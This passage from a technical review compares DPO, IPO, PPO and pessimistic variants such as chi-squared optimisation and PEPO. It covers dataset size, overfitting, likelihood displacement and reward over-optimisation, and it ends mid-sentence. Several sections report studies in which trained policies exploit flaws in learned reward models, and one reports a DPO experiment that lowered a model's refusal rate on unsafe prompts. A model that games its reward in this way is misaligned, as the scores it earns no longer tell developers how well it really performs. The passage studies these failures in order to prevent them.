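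These models were trained on news, so the Reddit columns are the better test of unseen prompts. On Reddit posts, using a tenth of the data lowered the win rate by about 3 points for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 for ORPO, while DPO and KTO showed no drop distinguishable from noise. A small dataset can therefore look sufficient on familiar prompts but lead to worse results on others. ORPO probably declined along with supervised fine-tuning because much of its loss function is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response.

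The test is weaker evidence about the number of *comparisons*, since fine-tuning alone beat DPO on news with either amount of data. The large model's style is also very consistent, so a network can learn it from few examples, while noisier human labels may require many more pairs. Even a tenth of this set was probably more than 20,000 pairs, well above the range in which Shi and colleagues saw DPO fall behind. The test didn't include PPO or GRPO.

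*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI, found that the best number of pairs for DPO depends on the task. The developers therefore tried several dataset sizes, much as they would try several learning rates. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, with no human labels, so cost was not a reason to use fewer pairs, and the developers would have had little reason to stop adding them if more always helped.

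### Millions of unlabelled prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tested whether adding millions of unlabelled prompts to RLHF improves the policy. They began with a million prompts and added five or six million more (the paper gives both figures), mostly on maths, coding, creative writing and following instructions. The table shows results for a model with about 25 billion parameters, including a separate score for out-of-distribution prompts.

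| Prompts for PPO | Overall score | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Original million | 37.7 | 40.5 |
| Original million and all the new prompts | 37.7 | 39.0 |
| Original million and selected new prompts, with maths and coding first | 38.8 | 43.6 |

Adding all the new prompts left the overall score unchanged and slightly lowered the score on out-of-distribution prompts. To find out why, the team checked its reward model's scores for the policy's responses to the new prompts. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the team read the responses, it found that many were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

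The team then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, on which the policy had more to learn and was less likely to be exploiting the reward model. In a separate test on a model with about 150 billion parameters, this selection alone raised the overall score from 34.0 to 35.1 and the out-of-distribution score from 35.0 to 37.9. The smaller model did worse with the lowest 20% or 50% than with the lowest 10%.

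Scores kept rising throughout training when rewards came from a program that checked the answers, but began to fall after about 2,100 steps when rewards came from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. More prompts are of little use if the policy learns to exploit the reward model before training reaches them.

Hou and colleagues saw a similar plateau with more than 200,000 prompts. The average reward rose throughout PPO training, but scores on maths and coding tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Generating more responses to each prompt also helped only a little. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt raised the average score over five benchmarks from 52.3 to 53.0. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the same increase raised it from 53.5 to 53.6.

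Here too, the variety of prompts seems to matter more than their number. When the *Olmo 3* team ran reinforcement learning only on prompts that tested precise instruction following, higher scores on that skill went with lower scores for general chat. Training on a mixture of maths, code, instructions and chat kept both scores high. Much of the reward came from automatic checks, so this isn't a test of human preferences, but the same trade-off could easily occur in RLHF.

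These results are compatible with PPO's gain in the experiment by Gou and Nguyen, because going from 20,000 prompts to 80,000 can help even if going from one million to six million doesn't. Gou and Nguyen also used the same reward model for training and final scoring, so exploiting its flaws would have counted as improvement.

### Varying size and domain together

None of the experiments described above both varies the number of comparisons and tests policies trained with each method in a new domain. Swamy and colleagues came closest, but they tested on Reddit posts like those in training. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a developer with 5,000 comparisons has more reason to choose RLHF than one with 100,000 when users' requests will be unlike the training prompts.

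The Reddit comparisons would be a good place to start because news articles can serve as the new domain for testing. Researchers could draw random subsets of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 pairs, each containing the previous one, with as few repeated prompts as possible. They would train two policies on each subset, one with DPO and the other with a reward model and GRPO, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. They would test every policy on new Reddit posts and on news articles.

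Researchers comparing dataset sizes would need to choose DPO's β separately for each size, since in Nika and colleagues' theory the best value is about nine times as high for 1,000 pairs as for 90,000. They would also need to choose the number of passes over the data carefully, because the same number of training steps means 90 times as many passes over the smallest subset as over the largest.

The experiment should include three versions of RLHF. The first would use only the prompts in the labelled subset, to isolate the effect of the reward model. The second would add the remaining Reddit posts, unlabelled, and the third would add unlabelled news articles. If only the third version beat DPO on news, the benefit would come from access to news prompts, not from a reward model that generalises better.

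A second set of runs could hold the total at 30,000 pairs and compare 30,000 prompts with one pair each against 5,000 prompts with six. The existing Reddit data may not contain enough pairs per prompt for this, in which case the team would need new labels.

Testing whether the gap between two methods changes with preference dataset size would require larger test sets than usual, because the change is calculated from four win rates, two at each size. If these are all near 50% and independent, the standard error of the change is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ test prompts, or 3.2 points with 1,000. For a change of 3 points to be two standard errors from zero, the researchers would need about 4,400 prompts in each domain, as well as several training runs at each size.

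## When and why direct methods overfit

Even with more comparisons, developers can train a model too hard on them. With DPO, the loss can keep falling while the policy's responses get worse, sometimes before the first pass over the data ends. Researchers often call all such cases overfitting, but that word usually implies good performance on the training data, and in some of these cases the policy does badly even on the prompts it trained on.

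### Labels that leave no room for disagreement

When each pair has only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that labels can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer one response to another, a single label can't show that 20% disagree, and three labels would still all agree about half the time.

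With $\beta$ at 0.1, an implicit-reward gap of 5 requires a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios. The policy then favours the chosen response over the rejected one $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as strongly as the reference model did. The loss is about 0.007, which is still above zero, so training keeps widening the gap. With $\beta$ at 1, a difference of 5 gives the same loss, so a higher $\beta$ slows the policy's departure from the reference model but doesn't stop it.

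Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO and RLHF both maximise under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of winning. Raising $q$ from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. In a small experiment with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO learned to give the overall winner every time, at every $\beta$ tested, although the only evidence for that response was one win over each rival.

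A reward model trained on the same labels would also need infinite rewards to fit them perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF overfits less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted with finite rewards. If it scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, for example, the optimal policy with $\beta$ at 1 has about 7 times the reference model's odds of producing the chosen response over the rejected one, however long reinforcement learning continues. Developers can also underfit DPO by stopping early, but then the effective strength of the KL penalty depends on when they stop. In RLHF, they can stop training the reward model early and still run reinforcement learning to its optimum.

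The paper proposes identity preference optimization (IPO), a direct method that replaces the log-odds with the plain probability of winning against a response drawn from the same source as the data. This probability can't exceed 1. Suppose that the source gives two responses equally often and one always beats the other. Counting a response against itself as half a win, the better one wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by $\beta$ gives a finite target for the gap between the log-ratios, and the loss for one pair is

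$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \frac{s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the implicit reward, as in DPO, and dividing by $\beta$ turns it back into a log-ratio. IPO's target is 5 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and the loss rises again if training goes past it. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, IPO's best policy chooses the better one 99.3% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 62% of the time when it is 1. DPO's best policy chooses it 100% of the time at either value. The IPO paper tested the method only on problems with a handful of possible responses, so it doesn't show how much a finite target helps a language model.

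### Probability that leaks to unseen responses

A finite target limits the gap between the two responses in a pair, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to responses outside the pair. Song and colleagues proved that this can happen with DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives a simpler example with three possible responses. The dataset compares only the first two, and the first is labelled as preferred. The table adds two example policies.

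| Probability of each response | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Policy A | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Policy B | 9.9% | 0.1% | 90% |

Both policies favour response 1 over response 2 by 99 to 1, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 both have a loss of 0.49. As the probability of response 2 approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum however the policy divides the remaining probability between responses 1 and 3. A policy that gives response 3 90% of the time and response 1 the rest therefore has the same loss as one that always gives response 1, even if response 3 is gibberish. IPO has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that infinitely many policies minimise its loss when the data never includes one of three responses.

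The example completes the proof of a theorem about PPO and DPO. If a reward model minimises its loss on a dataset and PPO finds the best policy for it, that policy also minimises DPO's loss, because the policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's score apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. But a policy that minimises DPO's loss isn't always one that RLHF could produce. In the example, DPO can end up with 90% of the probability on response 3, but RLHF can't put any there because the KL penalty would be infinite.

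Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods have the same set of solutions. The result here differs because the reference model gives response 3 a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were even one in a million, a reward model that scored response 3 about 1.5 points above response 1 would make policy B optimal for RLHF too. That reward model would still fit the data, which contains no comparisons involving response 3. Language models give every response some probability, so the theorem doesn't show that real RLHF is safe from this failure. But RLHF reaches policy B only if the reward model makes that particular mistake, whereas DPO can drift there with no term in its loss opposing it.

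The paper's simulation supports this distinction. It used small networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses, and its dataset covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. Both DPO and the reward model overrated responses that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept these responses unlikely.

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested direct methods on a small network that built sequences by choosing among three options at each step. They fine-tuned the network on three sequences, then trained it on a single comparison using DPO, IPO or SLiC, a direct method that stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected sequences once it reaches a set size. All three methods moved a good deal of probability to sequences the network never saw in training. Repeated DPO runs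 with the same $\beta$ moved different amounts, as we would expect if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

### PPO against DPO on safety, dialogue and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* then tested whether real models show the same weakness. Its safety experiment started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions and used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The chosen response to each prompt was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Models released with the dataset scored the results, with helpfulness measured relative to the published model Beaver.

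| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO in four rounds on new responses | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
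| PPO after further fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

Plain DPO made the model less helpful than it had been before preference training. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the reference model's responses and the dataset's. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses reduced the mismatch and improved both scores, which fits that explanation.

Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe cut DPO's helpfulness to roughly the level of the original fine-tuned model. Every remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one, so DPO could no longer learn from the data which of two safe answers was more helpful. The problem is a gap in the data's coverage rather than overfitting, and it may also explain why DPO did no better than fine-tuning on the helpful-base part of HH-RLHF.

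On the full HH-RLHF dataset, DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning but did worse than PPO. Average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.532 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.611 for DPO and 0.718 for PPO. When GPT-4 compared DPO and PPO directly, it preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. Running DPO in rounds narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO.

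DPO failed worst on competitive programming. The team trained Code Llama 34B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContests dataset. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten. Supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO solved 22.4%, and DPO solved none. After a single pass over the data, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. A model trained with DPO in rounds solved 3.2% of the problems.

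PPO's reward on this task came from running the programs on test cases, so there was no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. The result is strong evidence that DPO can collapse, but it doesn't show that RLHF based on comparisons would have succeeded. PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming dataset, a basic version of PPO with a small batch size scored 18.0%, far below the 38.6% from fine-tuning alone. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

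### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair when they are similar, as a correct and an incorrect program can be. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as the loss falls. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, but catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

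Displacement can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single preference pair, after fine-tuning it to give the chosen word. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

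The explanation lies in how a model turns its hidden representation into probabilities. Each token has a list of numbers, called its unembedding, and a token becomes more likely as its unembedding lines up better with the hidden representation. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction

$$W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}}$$

where $W$ stands for a token's unembedding. In a simplified case with one number per token, "Yes" might be 1, "No" −1 and "Never" −2. The direction is then −1 − (−2) = 1. A step of size 1 raises the raw score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. Subtracting two similar tokens removes most of what they have in common, and here that was the meaning the developer wanted to keep.

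For longer responses, the hidden representations along the way matter too. Write $H_w$ for the sum of these representations over the chosen response and $H_l$ for the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict this effect, so training on two responses that look different can still lower the probability of the chosen one.

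In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as preferable and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate on held-out prompts dropped by a similar amount. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall.

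The model had written both responses in each pair, so the pairs were on-policy when training began. Fresh responses alone therefore don't prevent displacement. The model failed on both its training prompts and new ones, so it hadn't memorised the training prompts at the expense of the new ones. Razin and colleagues add that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displacement may usually be harmless.

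Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a different account, based on how DPO's gradient changes during training. They describe a sharp drop in the probability of rejected responses, after which DPO mostly suppresses those responses instead of improving the chosen ones, and probability disperses to unseen responses. The loss $\ell$ depends on the two probabilities in the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \ell / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \ell / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

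If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, DPO's loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the chosen one's. Yan and colleagues contrast this with reward models, whose gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite. The contrast depends partly on using probabilities rather than log-probabilities. DPO's gradients on the two log-probabilities are also equal and opposite, and the log-probability takes the place of the reward model's score. A firmer difference is that a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other responses, whereas a reward model can lower two scores without raising any others.

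In Yan and colleagues' toy model, with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses became more likely at first and less likely later, while unseen responses gained probability. This took hundreds of passes over the data, and they say the toy model exaggerates the effect. They also trained two Baichuan2 models on maths problems, using either the model's own solutions or solutions from elsewhere. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

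| Source of the pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses from the model itself | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected response from the model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen response from the model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both responses from elsewhere | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on outside pairs clearly hurt the smaller model's score but raised the larger model's by 2 points, so the harm isn't inevitable. The scores average two maths benchmarks, one of which the team used only for testing.

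A fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't a reliable sign of trouble, however. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the reference model's own. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\big(s(x,y_w)\big) \approx -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

The average implicit reward of the chosen responses has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the policy can't improve without moving away. In their experiments, summary quality rose at first as this average fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

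### Quality against distance from the reference model

Rafailov and colleagues made the most systematic measurement of over-optimisation in direct methods. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them on about 92,000 comparisons with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method and model size. During and after a single pass through the comparisons, each policy summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared these summaries with the dataset's.

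For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. When the KL constraint was weak, most policies did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. At 128 pairs per step, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was rising for the first 150. The model trained on each pair only once, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

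The curves fit a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times the one at the peak. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match shows that direct methods have a similar rise and fall to RLHF, not that the cause is the same.

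The smallest model did worst. With the same settings, it moved further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters its quality declined little or not at all, which is the best evidence here that a finite target helps. But on the smaller models, IPO's quality still rose and then fell, as one would expect if part of the problem is probability shifting to responses outside the pairs.

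Response length explains some of the decline. In smaller models, length accounted for more of the implicit reward, so those models had learned a cruder rule. But penalising length didn't remove the rise and fall, and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest that a low $\beta$ is risky because it gives much more weight to the highest estimates when a token's value is averaged over its possible continuations. Suppose that ten continuations are equally likely under the reference model and all are truly worth 0, but the policy overrates one of them by 0.5. This error raises the token's estimated value by 0.06 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 0.28 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy can therefore favour a token because it overrates a continuation that appears in no training pair.

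### Passes, learning rates and noisy labels

The number of passes over the data does not reliably predict when a policy will get worse. Rafailov and colleagues saw declines within one pass, but Swamy and colleagues found that a second pass improved DPO's summaries of Reddit posts. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 33B on about 400,000 pairs, both as a reward model and with DPO. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose steadily for the reward model and fluctuated for DPO. After the second pass, DPO's accuracy improved much more slowly, which they interpret as overfitting, though a slowdown is weaker evidence of overfitting than a fall in accuracy would be.

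Learning rates vary too much between experiments to support a general limit. Rafailov and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ throughout. Karouzos and colleagues used a higher rate for DPO, and their Llama policy still improved on both Reddit posts and news. Model size, batch size and $\beta$ also differed, so it isn't clear how much the learning rate contributed.

Noisy labels should make overfitting worse, because DPO's loss pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards infinity even when the label is wrong. The safety experiment in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* gives some support for this. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses, which the paper describes as noisy or controversial, raised the share of safe responses by 9 percentage points and improved helpfulness. But this changed the kinds of pairs in the data as well as the amount of noise. A cleaner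 test would flip a random share of the labels and repeat the training.

There is even less evidence about unseen prompts. Rafailov and colleagues tested on new posts from the same source as the training data. Quality might peak earlier on news articles than on Reddit posts, since the comparisons contain less information about news, or the two might peak together. Karouzos and colleagues' scores can't show which happens because they are for finished policies.

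### How RLHF over-optimises

RLHF has these problems too, but it fails differently, because its policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how this happens by sorting the responses from an RLHF run by whether they contained any token that the reward model's training data didn't support at that point in the text. They then used a larger gold model to judge each response against one from the initial model.

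The reward model picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the responses were covered by its training data, about as often as on its ordinary test set, but only 58.1% of the time when they weren't, which is not far above chance. The share of responses outside that data grew as the policy trained, so the policy moved towards the responses that the reward model judged least accurately. Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit this drift, but Dai and colleagues object that it measures distance from the initial model instead of from the reward model's data, so it can also keep the policy from good responses that the reward model would judge correctly.

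DPO can shift probability to an unseen response that no one has scored. In RLHF, the policy first has to generate the response, and the reward model has to rate it highly. This means the KL penalty can apply, and developers can inspect responses during training, as ByteDance's team did. DPO generates no responses during training, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither its loss nor its ranking accuracy was strongly related to the quality of the summaries. To notice a decline in time, developers have to pause training at intervals, generate answers to held-out prompts and judge them, which uses up some of the time that DPO saves.

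## Changes to direct training meant to prevent overfitting

Developers can limit DPO's decline by stopping training early, but a better loss might make that unnecessary. Researchers have proposed several, and can use each one to test an explanation for the decline. If direct training with a new loss performed as well as RLHF on the same comparisons, DPO's loss would be the main cause, but if a gap remained, the likelier cause would be training on fixed responses.

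In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) take a theoretical approach to a similar question: whether over-optimisation is unavoidable because a fixed dataset contains too little information, or whether existing methods use that information badly. They conclude that the methods are at least part of the cause, and that a small change to DPO's formula gives a much stronger guarantee against over-optimisation.

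### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

The change relies on pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning with fixed data. Optimisation favours responses whose learned rewards are too high, and the largest errors tend to be where data is scarce. A pessimistic method therefore penalises responses that the data barely covers, so the policy gives them much probability only if their estimated reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

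Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's responses, and measure how well the data covers a policy $\pi$ by

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

averaged over the policy's own responses. This equals 1 for the reference model and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on responses like those in the dataset, its average error on the policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{C_\pi\, \varepsilon^2}$.

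A method achieves single-policy concentrability if its guarantee depends only on how well the data covers the one policy it has to match. If the data covers a good policy well, such a method will produce a policy nearly as good, however many bad responses are missing from the data. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered of all the policies that training could produce, much like Song and colleagues' global coverage.

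### A stronger penalty than KL

The KL penalty is too weak for this purpose because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm of a ratio of 500,000, for example, is only about 13. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the ratio itself, which amounts to a chi-squared divergence, and repeat DPO's derivation. With $z = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the implicit reward changes from $\beta \log z$ to

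$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

The logarithm is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, where the derivation fails. The method, chi-squared preference optimization, also clips the gap between the two implicit rewards in a pair. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training, compared with a limit of roughly 11 times under the new penalty.

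An example from the paper shows the difference. A prompt has four possible responses, two of them rare, and the dataset has 1,000 pairs. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in it, and then the data can't show which of the two is good. Suppose that the learned reward gets them the wrong way round. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the two formulas give these policies:

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | Chi-squared version |
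|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |

Both policies use the same mistaken reward, but DPO's policy earns a true reward of about 0.02, while the other earns about 0.5. Raising $\beta$ would protect DPO from the mistake but keep its policy too close to the reference model, which gives a bad response half the time.

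With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the chi-squared version falls short of any chosen policy $\pi^*$ by at most $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}/n}$, ignoring constants. The right $\beta$ depends on how well the data covers $\pi^*$, which developers don't normally know. Without this knowledge, the bound rises to $C_{\pi^*}/\sqrt{n}$.

### Imitating the chosen responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a different formula from a similar principle. They imagine an adversary who picks a reward function that fits the comparisons but scores the policy's responses as low as possible relative to some baseline, and they look for the policy that does best against it. With the dataset's chosen responses as the baseline, the problem reduces to DPO's loss plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss:

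$$\text{DPO loss} \;-\; \eta\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The term added to the DPO loss, weighted by the coefficient $\eta$, rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely. This discourages the policy from moving probability to unseen responses, which the DPO loss alone doesn't penalise.

The proof that this formula is pessimistic requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex or nearly so, which roughly means that a blend of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Huang and colleagues object that language models don't meet this condition, and prove that without it the method can fail just as DPO does.

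Liu and colleagues do, however, give a guarantee for new kinds of prompts, which most of this theory lacks. If $d_0$ is the distribution of training prompts and $d_1$ that of test prompts, the limit on the policy's shortfall grows by the factor

$$\max_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}$$

Suppose news articles make up 1% of the training prompts and all of the test prompts. The factor is then at least 100, and because the limit shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting it would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. If the training data contains no news, the factor is infinite and the guarantee disappears. The same argument applies to policies trained by any method. A policy can't beat the best response on any prompt, so a limit on its average shortfall for training prompts extends to other prompts in the same way.

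Liu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and another on a smaller mixture of datasets. On held-out prompts from the training source, GPT-4 rated the new method's responses above DPO's 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each test used only 150 prompts, so either lead could be due to chance.

They also tested on AlpacaEval 2, whose prompts come from other sources. The first model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 7.2% before preference training, 21.2% after DPO and 23.3% with the added loss. The second model's was 8.4%, 15.4% and 15.5%. The added loss improved the win rate much less than DPO itself did. The team argues that the training data covers the benchmark's prompts, citing a plot on which the two overlap, but the plot shows only two of the 1,536 dimensions of the prompts' embeddings.

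### Agreement among several policies

Both methods need to know roughly where the dataset's responses came from. With UltraFeedback, developers can't meet this condition, since GPT-4 and other models wrote the responses and their probabilities aren't public. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose PEPO, which uses disagreement between policies as the sign of poor coverage:

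1. Split the preference dataset into equal parts with no pairs in common.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen model, and each adds its own small set of trainable weights.
3. When generating text, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives each possible next token, then rescale these so that they add up to one.

For example, one policy might give three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another might give them 50%, 5% and 45%. The lowest values for each token are 50%, 5% and 5%, which rescale to 83%, 8% and 8%. The token that is likely under both policies gains probability, while each token that is likely under only one drops from that policy's 45% to 8%.

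Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO achieves single-policy concentrability without information about how the data was generated. But their proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, so comparisons for one prompt carry no information about another. The theorem therefore can't explain good performance on unseen prompts, which has to come from the network.

The experiments used UltraFeedback for training and Llama 3 70B to compare the trained models' responses to AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts with those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off once there were enough policies. Stopping DPO at its lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't solve the problem, because that loss was often higher when the win rate was better. The table gives each pessimistic method's win rate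 at its best pass.

| Win rate against the starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared version | DPO with fine-tuning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO also performed well with Yi 34B, the largest model in any of these tests. But part of its stability may come from shorter training, because with three policies and the same batch size, each policy takes a third as many steps per pass as DPO does. Combining several models also often helps for reasons unrelated to pessimism, and a comparison with a plain average of the same policies would measure that effect.

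### What splitting costs

Each extra policy leaves fewer comparisons for the others. In the theory, the limit on PEPO's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of parts the data is split into, and going from two parts to four requires four times as many comparisons to keep the same limit. In practice, Llama needed three parts and the 7-billion-parameter models needed two. Splitting the data further made Mistral and Zephyr, both of that size, worse.

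When UltraFeedback is split into three parts, each part still has about 20,000 pairs. A developer with 5,000 pairs would have fewer than 1,700 per policy, which is in the range where Shi and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than a separate reward model. PEPO could easily do more harm than good at that size, but Barla and colleagues didn't test it on a small preference dataset. They suggest that letting the parts share some pairs might use the data better.

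The theory gives little help in choosing the number of parts. In a small simulation with one prompt and 20 possible answers, the theorem would require 32 parts for 95% confidence, but three worked best and using more slowed learning.

PEPO also takes more computation to run, because every policy has to process each token, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers can train further. An exact version, which generates whole responses and rejects those on which the policies disagree, took about 80 hours to answer the benchmark's prompts, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token version.

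### Reweighting old responses

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the growing mismatch between the policy and the fixed responses. Write $h$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in a pair, as in IPO. When $h$ is small, DPO's loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

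The second term widens the gap, and the third limits it. The third term would act like a KL penalty if the current policy had generated the responses. With responses from the reference model, it acts this way only while the policy is still close to that model.

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Here it multiplies each pair's loss by

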